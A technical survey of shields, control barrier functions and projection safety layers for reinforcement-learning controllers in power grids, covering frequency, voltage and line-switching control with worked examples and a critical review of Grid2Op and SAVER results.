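# Shields and Lyapunov-based safety layers for learned controllers in power grids

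## How grids are controlled, and what a safety guarantee says

Shields and Lyapunov-based safety layers are added to machine-learned controllers in electric power grids. They are meant to keep the grid stable, and its frequency, voltages and line flows within limits, whatever the learned part of the controller proposes. The learned part is a policy, a rule that turns measurements into actions, and is usually a neural network. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy through trial and error to raise a numerical score. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe, and a bad action on a grid can damage equipment or cause a blackout.

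A shield checks each proposed action against a model of the grid and blocks or replaces it if the model predicts that the action would be unsafe. A safety layer moves a continuous action, such as a power setting, to a nearby one that meets the constraints. A control barrier function converts a limit into a condition on the action at every moment. Some controllers need no separate safety mechanism, because their structure allows a proof of stability using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that only falls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dates the first application of safe reinforcement learning to power systems to 2020, in a study of electric-vehicle charging.

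### Four control tasks

All the synchronous generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When consumption exceeds generation, the rotating machines supply the difference from their kinetic energy, and the frequency falls. Restoring the balance is called frequency response. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012), from the body that sets reliability standards in North America, describes primary control as the immediate reaction of generator governors, motors and other devices to local conditions. Secondary control corrects the underlying imbalance and is handled by the organisation that balances supply and demand in an area. The trade publication EEPower's *frequency control in a power system* gives response times of 15 to 30 seconds for primary control and 200 seconds for secondary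 control, with a tertiary stage after 15 minutes to rebuild reserves. The conventional primary rule is droop control, under which a device changes its power output in proportion to the frequency deviation. Inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, can react faster and follow almost any other rule, which makes a learned rule attractive.

Frequency limits specify how far the frequency may deviate and for how long. For Great Britain, the table *Frequency quality defining parameters referred to in Article 127* sets a standard range of ±200 mHz around nominal, a maximum steady-state deviation of 500 mHz and a maximum instantaneous deviation of 800 mHz. After a disturbance, the frequency must return to within 500 mHz of nominal in one minute and to within 200 mHz in fifteen minutes. For continental Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016)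 lists an unlimited operating time between 49.0 and 51.0 Hz and 30 minutes between 51.0 and 51.5 Hz. Engineers pay particular attention to the nadir, the lowest frequency after a disturbance, because a low enough nadir triggers automatic disconnection of customers.

Voltage differs from place to place, so unlike frequency, it is regulated locally. Distribution grids carry power from a substation to customers, mostly along tree-shaped networks. In strong midday sun, rooftop panels send power back toward the substation, which raises nearby voltages. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual voltage band as 0.95 to 1.05 per unit (p.u.), or within 5% of the nominal value. Volt/Var control keeps voltages in this band by injecting or absorbing reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that oscillates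 between source and load without delivering net energy. *PowerGym* (2021), a simulation environment for this task, includes controllable voltage regulators, switchable capacitors and batteries. The regulators and capacitors are mechanical devices that move in steps, and operators ration their use over minutes or hours, while inverters adjust continuously and within seconds or less.

Emergency load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save supply for the rest. It is a form of emergency control, which begins after a fault and, according to Su and colleagues, often has to act within tens of milliseconds. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) poses a typical version as a learning problem. The controller may shed up to 20% of the total load at a bus (a node of the network) at any instant, and all bus voltages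 have to stay within a recovery profile, a set of limits that depend on the time since the fault. A voltage that would be unacceptable in normal operation can therefore be acceptable just after a short circuit but violate the profile a little later.

Line switching concerns transmission grids, which carry bulk power at high voltage and contain loops. Power between two places therefore takes several routes, and opening a line, closing it again or regrouping the connections inside a substation redistributes the flows without any change in generation. The flow on each line must stay within its rating, the largest flow it can carry without overheating. Conductors heat over minutes, so operators usually have minutes to correct an overload. If protection equipment disconnects an overloaded line, its flow moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Operators also commonly require that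 the grid remain within limits after the loss of any single component. A line is either open or closed, so a switching action has no obvious "nearby" safe substitute.

### Two equations

Proofs about frequency mostly start from the swing equation, which relates the frequency at each bus to the balance of power there. In the form that Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, use, it consists of two lines for each bus i:

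dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the phase angle of the voltage at bus i, and ωᵢ is the deviation of the frequency from nominal. Mᵢ is the inertia constant, which determines how slowly the frequency reacts to an imbalance. The net power injection before control is pᵢ, and Dᵢ combines the natural response of generators and frequency-sensitive loads. The controller is the function uᵢ, which sets the reduction in power. It is positive when the frequency is too high and negative, meaning an increase in power, when the frequency is too low. Droop control is the special case uᵢ = kᵢωᵢ, where kᵢ is a fixed positive constant. A learned controller replaces this formula with a neural network. Bᵢⱼ is the susceptance of the line between buses i and j, which is zero if no line connects them, and each sine term is the power that flows from i to j.

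Cui and colleagues simplify the equation by assuming that every voltage magnitude is exactly 1 p.u., that lines lose no power and that reactive power plays no part. These assumptions suit transmission grids with small resistances and well-regulated voltages. The equation also omits the dynamics of turbines and of the instruments that measure frequency. Cui and colleagues prove their theorem for this second-order model, but their simulations use a sixth-order generator model with turbines, governors and inverter measurement loops. Good behaviour in those simulations is evidence about the more detailed grid, but the theorem does not cover that more detailed model.

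For voltage the standard starting point is a linear model of a tree-shaped distribution grid:

v = Xq + v̂, with v̂ = Rp + 1

The vector v holds the voltage magnitudes, in per unit, at all buses other than the substation. The vectors q and p hold the reactive and active power injections at those buses, positive when power enters the grid. R and X are matrices computed from the resistances and reactances of the lines. The entry Xᵢⱼ is the total reactance of the lines shared by the paths from the substation to buses i and j. The vector 1 is a vector of ones, representing the nominal voltage at the substation, and v̂ contains everything that the reactive-power controller cannot change.

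Suppose a line with reactance 0.04 connects the substation to bus 1, and another with reactance 0.06 connects bus 1 to bus 2. Then X₁₁ = X₁₂ = X₂₁ = 0.04 and X₂₂ = 0.10. If solar power has raised the voltages at the two buses to 1.03 and 1.07 p.u., an inverter at bus 2 that absorbs 0.3 p.u. of reactive power lowers them to 1.018 and 1.04 p.u., which brings bus 2 back into the band. The voltage at bus 1 changes even though the inverter is at bus 2, so a controller that measures only its own bus also affects voltages it does not measure.

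The linear model leaves out line losses, and most proofs also hold p constant while q adjusts, on the grounds that active power changes much more slowly. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, state that stability from every starting point in the linear model implies only local stability in the true nonlinear grid, that is, from starting points close enough to the equilibrium. They leave how close to future work. Designers deal with the linear model's error in different ways. *SAVER* (2021), a safety layer for voltage control, takes R and X as known and relies on earlier checks of the linear model against real data. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) adds a bound on the linearisation error, so that the set of actions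 it accepts lies inside the truly safe set. This is more cautious, provided the bound is correct.

### Reinforcement learning and the limits of penalties

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of decisions. At each step t the policy π receives the state sₜ of the grid and outputs an action aₜ; the grid, or a simulator of it, moves to a new state and returns a number rₜ, the reward. The training algorithm looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards,

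J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where E denotes the average over all the ways events may unfold and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the policy is a neural network, the algorithm estimates how J would change with each of the network's weights, moves the weights a little in the direction of improvement and repeats. In the frequency problem of Cui and colleagues, the state consists of angles and frequency deviations, the action is the power that each inverter adds or withdraws, and the cost to minimise combines the largest frequency deviation with the control effort.

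A learning algorithm has to try some bad actions to find out which ones are good, and most methods choose what to try partly at random. Yu and colleagues point out that such exploration does not account for risk, which is why grid researchers train their policies in simulators. However, the simulator differs from the real grid, so a policy that performs well in one may not perform well in the other. Realistic public simulators are also hard to build because, as *PowerGym* notes, utilities treat the layouts and settings of their distribution systems as proprietary.

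The simplest way to bring safety into this scheme is to subtract a penalty from the reward. A voltage penalty might add up the amounts by which bus voltages lie outside the band and multiply the sum by a weight λ. The algorithm still maximises average reward, however, so frequent gains can outweigh a rare violation. For example, running a feeder close to its upper voltage limit might save 10 units of cost a day but cause a violation on one day in a thousand, at a penalty of 1,000 units. The expected penalty is then 1 unit a day, so the policy with the highest expected reward accepts the violations.

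A penalty of 100,000 units would reverse that calculation, but only if the violation appears in the training data. There is about a 61% chance that it never occurs in 500 simulated days, in which case the size of the penalty makes no difference. Cui and colleagues point out that training covers a limited number of samples, while the controller has to stabilise the grid from a whole region of states, so a policy that looks reasonable in training may destabilise the system in testing. No penalty weight λ is correct in general. Su and colleagues describe policies that ignore the constraint when λ is too small, explore too little when it is too large, and sometimes hover at the boundary and occasionally cross it.

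### Stability is not the same as staying within limits

Let x stand for the full state of the grid, for instance all angles and frequency deviations, and let x* be an equilibrium, a state at which nothing changes. Stability, in the sense relevant here, is return to the equilibrium after a disturbance:

x(t) → x* as t → ∞.

The starting states from which this happens form the region of attraction. Constraint satisfaction is a different requirement, which applies at every moment:

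0.95 ≤ vᵢ(t) ≤ 1.05 for every bus i and every time t.

The usual route to a proof of constraint satisfaction is forward invariance. A set C of states is forward invariant if a state that starts in it never leaves:

x(0) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0.

If C lies inside the limits, the system is safe from any starting state in C. The set of all states within the limits often cannot serve as C, because a frequency may be just inside its band but falling too fast for any available device to stop it before it leaves the band.

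*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) connects invariance and return to equilibrium to an older distinction in computer science. Invariance corresponds to the requirement that bad things never happen, return to equilibrium corresponds to the requirement that good things eventually happen, and each has its own kind of certificate.

A Lyapunov function V certifies stability. It meets the conditions

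V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 for every other x.

Because V keeps decreasing and has its only minimum at x*, we can conclude, without solving the equations of motion, that the state approaches x*. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) states the weaker condition dV/dt ≤ 0, which by itself guarantees that the state stays near the equilibrium but not that it returns there.

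A control barrier function h certifies forward invariance. It is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside, and in every state some available action has to achieve

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Take a lower limit of 0.8 Hz below nominal, let h be the distance to it in hertz, and choose α(h) = h per second. At a deviation of −0.6 Hz the frequency may then fall by at most 0.2 Hz per second, and at −0.8 Hz it may not fall at all. The words "some available action" matter, since an empty battery may have none to offer. Terminology and signs vary in the literature: Kushwaha and Biron count h ≤ 0 as safe, and the "barrier function method" in the review by Su and colleagues is a term added to the training objective, a steep relative of the penalty, rather than a condition on each action.

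A small case shows how far apart stability and constraint satisfaction can be. An isolated grid has just lost a generator. Let y be the frequency deviation in hertz and z the power still missing, measured by the rate in hertz per second at which it pulls the frequency down. A controller fills the gap at a speed proportional to the deviation:

dy/dt = −z − 0.5y, dz/dt = 0.25y.

The function V = y² + 4z² has the derivative −y². V never rises, and it stops falling only at the instants when y passes through zero, so the grid returns to nominal frequency from every starting state. If the grid starts at y = 0 and z = 1, the frequency drops for 2.4 seconds and reaches 1.09 Hz below nominal. After about 6.3 seconds it is back within 0.2 Hz of nominal, and it stays there. This response easily meets the British recovery times but breaks the 0.8 Hz instantaneous limit. V falls throughout the drop, from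 4 at the start to 2.4 when the frequency is lowest, because the shortfall shrinks faster than the frequency error grows.

A Lyapunov function can still provide a guarantee about limits, since a state that starts with V below some value keeps it below that value. In the example, the largest such region inside the 0.8 Hz limit covers initial shortfalls of up to 0.4 Hz per second. Shortfalls are in fact harmless up to about 0.73 Hz per second, so nearly half of the harmless cases fall outside it. Ames and colleagues make a related criticism, that this use of Lyapunov functions is overly restrictive because it also makes every smaller level set invariant, which safety does not require.

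*Distributed transient frequency control in power networks* (2018) notes that even when a grid's generators stay synchronised, an individual generator may exceed its frequency limits before the grid reaches equilibrium, which could cause generator failure and a blackout. The paper's controller is therefore designed to meet two separate constraints, one for stability and one for keeping frequency within the required band.

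### The five parts of a guarantee

Any guarantee for a controller holds only under certain conditions. Comparing two guarantees requires knowing which property each one secures, which model it assumes, which starting states and disturbances it covers, how strong it is, and which phase of the controller's life it applies to, such as training or deployment.

A theorem in *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025) is a good example of a safety guarantee. It shows that a control area's frequency stays inside its band if it starts there, and otherwise moves steadily towards the band and enters it in finite time. This property combines forward invariance with recovery. The theorem does not specify the recovery time. Simulations put it at roughly three seconds, but an operator who has to meet a deadline would want the theorem to guarantee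 a time.

The model is the easiest part of a safety guarantee to overlook, because the theorem can be proved even if the model doesn't match the real grid. Su and colleagues caution that constraints which hold in theory may fail in deployment when the simulation differs from the real system, or when renewable output and load are uncertain.

Safety guarantees differ in which starting states and disturbances they cover. The stability proof of Cui and colleagues applies to states in which the angles of any two connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, a large region that includes most operating points of interest. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a barrier function which keeps a set invariant without disturbances keeps only a relaxed version of that set invariant under persistent disturbances, so a designer who needs the original limit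 has to build in a margin.

Safety guarantees commonly come in three strengths: the constraint holds always, with a stated probability, or on average. The weaker two permit more than their wording may suggest. A voltage constraint that holds with 99% probability at each five-minute step allows about three violations a day. If a bus's excess over 1.05 p.u. must average no more than 0.001 p.u. over a day, the bus can spend 28 minutes at 1.10 p.u. and still comply. Bui, Das and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications*, separate constraints on expected cumulative cost from state-wise constraints, which every transition must satisfy. Su and colleagues class Lyapunov methods, shields, safety layers and projection methods as capable of enforcing hard constraints, which allow no violations. For Lyapunov methods, that label fits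 the stability requirement, but the small case above shows why it does not automatically extend to a frequency band.

A safety guarantee can cover training, deployment or both. Unsafe actions in a simulator harm nobody, so if all training happens there, only the finished policy has to be safe. If a policy keeps learning on a live grid, every intermediate version and every exploratory action has to be safe. Such cases are still rare. Su and colleagues find that training in real environments happens mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, while work on power grids relies mostly on simulation.

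## Shields that test switching actions before they are carried out

An unsafe switching action has no nearby safe substitute, so the usual protection for line switching is a shield. How much a shield protects the grid depends on how far ahead it tests each action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) devised a test that covers the entire future, to the extent that its model is right. Shields tried on simulated transmission grids typically test each action one five-minute step ahead.

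### Solving a safety game in advance

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield before learning begins. The designer writes a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step", and software translates it into a safety automaton. This finite-state machine reads each observation and action in turn and enters an error state as soon as the sequence breaks a rule. Because the automaton keeps track of past events, a rule can, for example, require a breaker that has just opened to stay open for three steps.

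The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states. It can leave out probabilities and everything irrelevant to safety. However, it must be conservative, meaning that whatever can happen in the real environment must also be possible in the abstraction.

The worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must hold each new position for at least three seconds, much as a switch in a grid must stay put for a while after it moves. The abstraction includes these bounds but not the heater's energy consumption, which the learner has to minimise.

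Software then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between two players who take turns. The system player picks an action, and the environment player picks what happens next from everything the abstraction allows. The system player loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states. Solving it means finding the winning region W, the set of states from which the system player can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. The calculation starts with the set W₀ of all states that break no rule and repeatedly discards those without a safe way onward:

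Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action in s leads only to states in Wₖ }

The number of states is finite, so the discarding eventually stops, and the remaining set is W. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, calls a state dangerous if the environment can force a violation from it. Such a state may not break any rule yet, as when a car is still on the road but too close to a cliff to brake in time.

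In each state of W, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to lead back into W. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. In that time it may add 6 litres while nothing flows out, which would fill a tank that held 94 litres. A test that covered only the next second would still allow the valve to open at 97 litres.

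Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that it interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could make that action lead to a violation. W is therefore forward invariant under the shield. If the system starts in W and the abstraction is correct, the rules hold at every step, during training and after deployment, for any policy.

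Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, and that a shield cannot prevent harm from something the model omits. In the 2017 construction, the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won by the system player, and every action from then on counts as safe. Suppose a grid model assumes that no two lines fail together, and a storm takes out two at once. The shield then stops restricting the policy when the grid is already weakened, unless the designer has added a fallback. For states outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues suggest using a fixed emergency action or the least risky action available.

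### Where the shield sits and how certain it is

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. If the policy submits a ranking of actions, the post-shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes a shield from a model and a safety property and passes it to the learner as a list of forbidden actions. Its demonstrations use small mazes with lava or a pursuer, which are very different from a power system.

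A post-shield can be added to a finished policy without retraining, which would suit a grid operator who buys a trained controller. The shield has to stay in place permanently, because a policy whose unsafe choices were always replaced during training may never have learned to avoid them.

Sometimes no action is certain to be safe. For example, if the model allows a storm to cut any line at any time, the winning region may be empty, in which case no shield can guarantee safety. Könighofer and colleagues describe a probabilistic shield that permits an action if the lowest achievable probability of a violation within a set number of steps afterward is at most ε.

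The word "achievable" weakens this guarantee, because the calculation assumes that the policy will act as safely as possible afterwards, which it may not do. In an example from the review, the policy chooses four times between a harmless action and one that fails with 10% probability, and ε is 0.1. The shield permits the risky action every time, since choosing only harmless actions afterwards would keep the risk from that point on at 10%. A policy that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

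### A shielded power converter

Currents and voltages vary continuously, so modelling them as a finite game requires dividing the possible states into small regions. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) did this for a boost converter, a device that raises a direct voltage from 10 V to 15 V by alternately storing energy in a coil and releasing it. The controller has to keep the output within 0.5 V of the target and should switch as rarely as possible. The finest version had 7 million regions. The software simulated each action from a few evenly spaced points in every region, recorded which regions the device reached, and solved the resulting game. With four points per dimension, this took 1 hour and 19 minutes.

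A few simulations can miss a region that the device can reach, and the game then underestimates what can go wrong. Brorholt and colleagues therefore claim no hard guarantee. They tested their shields statistically, by running a randomly acting controller under the shield for a million episodes. They found no violations for the converter, which gives a 99% confidence interval of 99.9995% to 100% for the probability that an episode is safe. But if each episode lasted 120 microseconds, the period for which the study reports the converter's performance, the lower end of the interval is still compatible with one violation every 24 seconds of continuous operation.

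A rigorous calculation of the reachable regions would remove this uncertainty, but it can take much longer. For a simpler system, a bouncing ball that a controller has to keep in motion, it took 41 hours, against 19 minutes for sampling. Tests on the ball also showed that a sampled shield can fail, since they found an unsafe run when the shield used a coarser division and only two points per dimension.

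### One-step tests on transmission grids

Most research on learned line switching uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a Grid2Op benchmark built with several European grid operators, describes what the simulator models. Grid2Op solves the alternating-current power-flow equations, limits how fast generators can change their output, and imposes cooldowns, periods in which a controller may not switch the same line again. A controller can open or close lines, regroup the connections inside a substation, or change the output of generators. Each time step is five minutes.

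In the version that *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses, a line that stays above its limit for three steps disconnects automatically and remains out of service for another twelve. The simulation ends early if the grid splits into separate parts or some customers lose supply.

Solving a full safety game for such a grid is far beyond current methods. One standard test grid has 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 loads. Counting both ends of every line, it has 177 connections, each of which can be assigned to either of two busbars in its substation. This gives 2¹⁷⁷, or about 2 × 10⁵³, arrangements, even without including power flows in the state. Könighofer and colleagues say the best shielding methods can handle billions of states. An abstraction could merge many of the arrangements, but it would have to remain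 conservative about the flow on every line, and in a network with loops those flows depend on all the connections together.

Designers therefore use a cheaper test. The shield takes the present state of the grid and the proposed action, calculates the power flows one step later, and divides the flow on each line ℓ by the line's limit to obtain its predicted loading ρ̂(ℓ). It accepts the action if

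max over all lines ℓ of ρ̂(ℓ) ≤ ρmax,

where ρmax is 1 or slightly less. Grid2Op has a built-in function for this calculation. Zhou and colleagues note that real operators use similar simulations to check their actions, and that the function's prediction may deviate from what then happens.

When an action fails the test, some shields replace it with "do nothing" and others look for a better action. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) includes an algorithm that runs when the grid is already unsafe. It simulates a few corrective actions, picks the one that relieves the overload most without causing a collapse, and uses the outcome to guide learning.

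### Safe now, with no safe action later

The one-step test checks that the next state breaks no rule (that it lies in W₀), but not that it lies in W. A three-step example shows what can go wrong when the next state is in W₀ but outside W.

Three identical lines, A, B and C, supply all of a town's power. Each can carry 100 MW, and the flow divides equally among the lines in service. After the controller switches a line, a cooldown prevents it from switching that line again for six steps. Demand is 180 MW in the first step, 190 MW in the second and 210 MW in the third.

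In step 1, a badly trained policy proposes opening C. Lines A and B would then carry 90 MW each, so the highest predicted loading is 90% and the shield accepts the action. In step 2, the shield accepts doing nothing, which puts 95 MW on each line. In step 3, doing nothing would put 105 MW on each line. Opening A or B would put all 210 MW on the other, and the controller cannot close C yet because of the cooldown. Every remaining option fails the test. After three steps of overload, Grid2Op's rule disconnects A and B, and the town loses its supply. If C had stayed closed, no line would have carried more than 70 MW.

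The shield predicted every flow correctly, but by the time it predicted an overload, the mistake was irreversible. The backward calculation would have prevented the mistake. Its first round discards the state at the start of step 3 because that state has no safe successor. The second round discards the state at the start of step 2 because its only permitted future leads to the state already discarded. Opening C in step 1 would then lead outside W, so the shield blocks it. This assumes that the model allows demand to rise to 210 MW, since a shield built for a maximum of 200 MW would have allowed the action.

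Checking every sequence of actions more than one step ahead takes a lot of computation. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) counts 66,918 possible topology actions for its test grid, which makes about 4.5 billion sequences of two. Some controllers search selectively instead. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) mentions one that explores sequences of topology actions and is modelled on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a search can find dead ends that a one-step test misses, but it cannot prove that an action is safe, because the events that lead to failure may lie on a branch it did not explore.

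Operators usually require the grid to survive the loss of any single component. This rule would have stopped the policy in the example. Before C opens, the town can lose any one line and the other two will carry 90 MW each. After C opens, losing A would put 180 MW on B. A shield could enforce the rule by repeating its simulation for each line that might fail. On a grid with 59 lines, that means 59 extra power-flow calculations for each action it considers. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not check for such losses systematically and relies on random disconnections. The rule would force the policy to keep capacity in reserve, which a one-step test alone does not, but it would not exclude every dead end.

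### What the Grid2Op studies found

The strongest result for action filtering comes from the controller of Zhou and colleagues, which won both tracks of the 2020 contest "Learning to Run a Power Network". A neural network proposes the 100 actions it rates highest, and the one-step simulation removes those that break the grid's rules. The controller then carries out the remaining action with the lowest predicted peak loading. The contest tested each entry on 24 unseen scenarios. The controller scored 59.26 against the runner-up's 46.89 in the track with sudden line outages, but only 25.53 against 24.66 in the track with a growing share of renewable generation.

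The method rejects actions that fail the test and picks the best of those that pass, and the scores do not separate the two effects. With only one candidate, performance was similar to that of earlier reinforcement-learning methods, and it rose steadily as the number of candidates grew. Zhou and colleagues describe the chosen actions as strictly meeting the constraints, but this holds for only one step, and only if at least one candidate passes and the simulation is accurate.

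Even a rule that involves no prediction can greatly extend how long a controller keeps the grid running. Marchesini and colleagues trained standard algorithms with and without the instruction to do nothing as long as every line is below 95% of its capacity. On a grid with 14 substations, one algorithm, PPO, kept the grid running for an average of 74% of a month without the rule and 99% with it. Another, DQN, improved from 7% to 86%. On a grid with 36 substations and random outages, PPO improved only from 6% to 17%. So when a shield replaces rejected actions with "do nothing" and the grid survives longer, the improvement may come simply from the controller acting less often.

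*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports on a one-step shield in Grid2Op. The shield rejects any action with a predicted line loading above 0.98, where 1 is the line's thermal limit, and does nothing instead. A hierarchical version adds a policy that proposes topology goals. Malik writes that the shield enforces safety as a "runtime invariant" that does not depend on how good the policy is.

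| Test | Controller | Steps survived, of 200 | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid after a forced outage | Policy alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid after a forced outage | Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid after a forced outage | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Policy alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
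| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical policy alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Peak loading averaged 1.14 with the shield active, so the shield cannot have maintained an invariant that keeps loading below 1. This is probably because the shield carries out "do nothing" without testing it, although an outage can overload a line before the controller acts and make doing nothing unsafe too. Suppose doing nothing would leave the worst line at 1.20, and opening another line would bring it down to 1.05. The shield would reject opening the other line because 1.05 is above the threshold, and the worst line would stay at 1.20. The selection rule of Zhou and colleagues would favour opening the other line. In the appendix, Malik also restricts the controller to doing nothing or opening a single line, so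 it cannot close a line again.

The hierarchical controller stayed well below the limits after outages. But its shield intervened only once every four episodes on average, so the policy seems to be responsible for most of this result. The outage test did not include the hierarchical policy without a shield, which would have shown whether this is true.

On the large grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the unshielded policy, so the test provides little evidence about which one is safer. Peak loading was 0.87 for the full system and 0.88 for the unshielded policy. At five minutes a step, the test also covered less than 17 hours, whereas episodes in *RL2Grid* last a month.

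The paper is a single-author preprint that appears to be an unfinished draft. One passage still contains an instruction to replace the figures with the proper charts. Malik gives the large grid 118 buses, 59 lines and 37 loads, but Marchesini and colleagues list those line and load counts for a grid with 36 substations. The paper's results are therefore weak evidence for or against this kind of shield, though they show how far measured behaviour can be from a claimed guarantee.

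Another result fits the example of the three lines. On the small grid without forced outages, a controller that chose actions at random and filtered them for safety kept the grid running for 102 steps on average, compared with 164 for the learned policy without a shield and 188 with one. If passing the one-step test at every step were enough to keep the grid running, the random controller should have lasted as long as the others. Malik does not report why the random controller's episodes ended, so dead ends are only one possible cause. Malik lists prediction over several steps as future work, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay.

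## Safety layers that move an action to the nearest safe one

Unlike a line switch, an inverter allows small corrections, such as injecting slightly less reactive power or absorbing some instead. When a policy proposes an unsafe power setting, a safety layer can therefore change it just enough to meet the limits. The usual method is projection, which solves an optimisation problem to find the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the constraints. Yu and colleagues find that projection is the most popular way to handle safety constraints in reinforcement learning for power systems.

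### Projection onto voltage limits

With the linear voltage model v = Xq + v̂, the safety layer solves this problem at every control step:

minimise ½‖q − qπ‖² over q, subject to v_min ≤ Xq + v̂ ≤ v_max

Here qπ is the policy's proposal, and v_min and v_max are the voltage limits. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably. *SAVER* uses a program of this form.

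For example, suppose a single bus has v̂ = 1.06 p.u. and X = 0.05. The policy outputs a reactive power injection of 0.4 p.u., which would raise the voltage to 1.06 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.08 p.u. The upper limit requires 1.06 + 0.05q ≤ 1.05, so q can be at most −0.2. The layer returns −0.2, and the inverter absorbs reactive power instead of injecting it. If the policy had output −0.3, the predicted voltage would have been 1.045 p.u. and the layer would have left the action unchanged.

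After projection, every proposal above −0.2 gives a predicted voltage of exactly 1.05 p.u. Projection therefore tends to put the grid at its limit, where even a small prediction error causes a violation.

With several buses, correcting one voltage also changes the others. Suppose that in the two-bus feeder from the first section, with X₁₁ = X₁₂ = X₂₁ = 0.04 and X₂₂ = 0.10, v̂ is 1.06 at bus 1 and 1.07 at bus 2, and the policy proposes no reactive power. The smallest correction that brings bus 1 down to its limit of 1.05 p.u. absorbs 0.125 p.u. at each bus but leaves bus 2 at 1.0525 p.u. The smallest correction for bus 2 alone leaves bus 1 just above the limit, at 1.0503 p.u. The quadratic program enforces both limits together and absorbs 0.083 p.u. at bus 1 and 0.167 p.u. at bus 2, which puts both voltages at 1.05 p.u.

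If only one limit is binding, a simple formula gives the nearest safe action without a solver. *SAVER* argues that this formula does not suit voltage control in general, because several buses often reach their limits at the same time.

Sometimes no safe action exists. If the inverter in the single-bus example can absorb only 0.1 p.u., it can lower the voltage only to 1.055 p.u. A designer can have the layer minimise the violation instead, but the voltage guarantee no longer applies at that step.

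Looking only one step ahead is less of a weakness here than it was for line switching. In the linear model, the voltage depends only on the present power injections, and an inverter's reactive power in one step does not restrict what it can do in the next, so its own earlier actions cannot lead to a dead end like the one in the three-line example. A battery's earlier actions do restrict its later ones. If a layer charges a battery all morning to hold voltages down, the battery may be full by noon, when solar output peaks.

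### Where the constraints come from

How well a projection works depends on how accurately it predicts the voltage response to an action. Designers can take this response from a known network model, calculate it from the physics at the present operating point, or learn it from data.

*SAVER*, which relies on a known model, compared a reinforcement-learning policy with the same kind of policy followed by the safety layer on a standard 13-bus feeder. The layer predicted voltages with the linear model, while the simulator calculated the actual voltages with the full power-flow equations. The layer reduced the frequency of voltages outside the limits from 10.82% to 0.01%. For a simple linear control rule that accounted for the limits, the rate was 9.96%. The layer raised average reactive power by 19%, from 1.543 to 1.829 kVAR, and decision time from 9 to about 19 milliseconds.

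The test covered 14,420 samples at six-second intervals, or about one day of operation. The policy's reward penalised deviations from nominal voltage but had no extra penalty for crossing a limit, so the comparison does not show how much the layer would add to a policy trained with such a penalty. *SAVER* says the remaining violations may have come from errors in the linear model or from situations in which reactive power alone could not bring the voltage back within limits.

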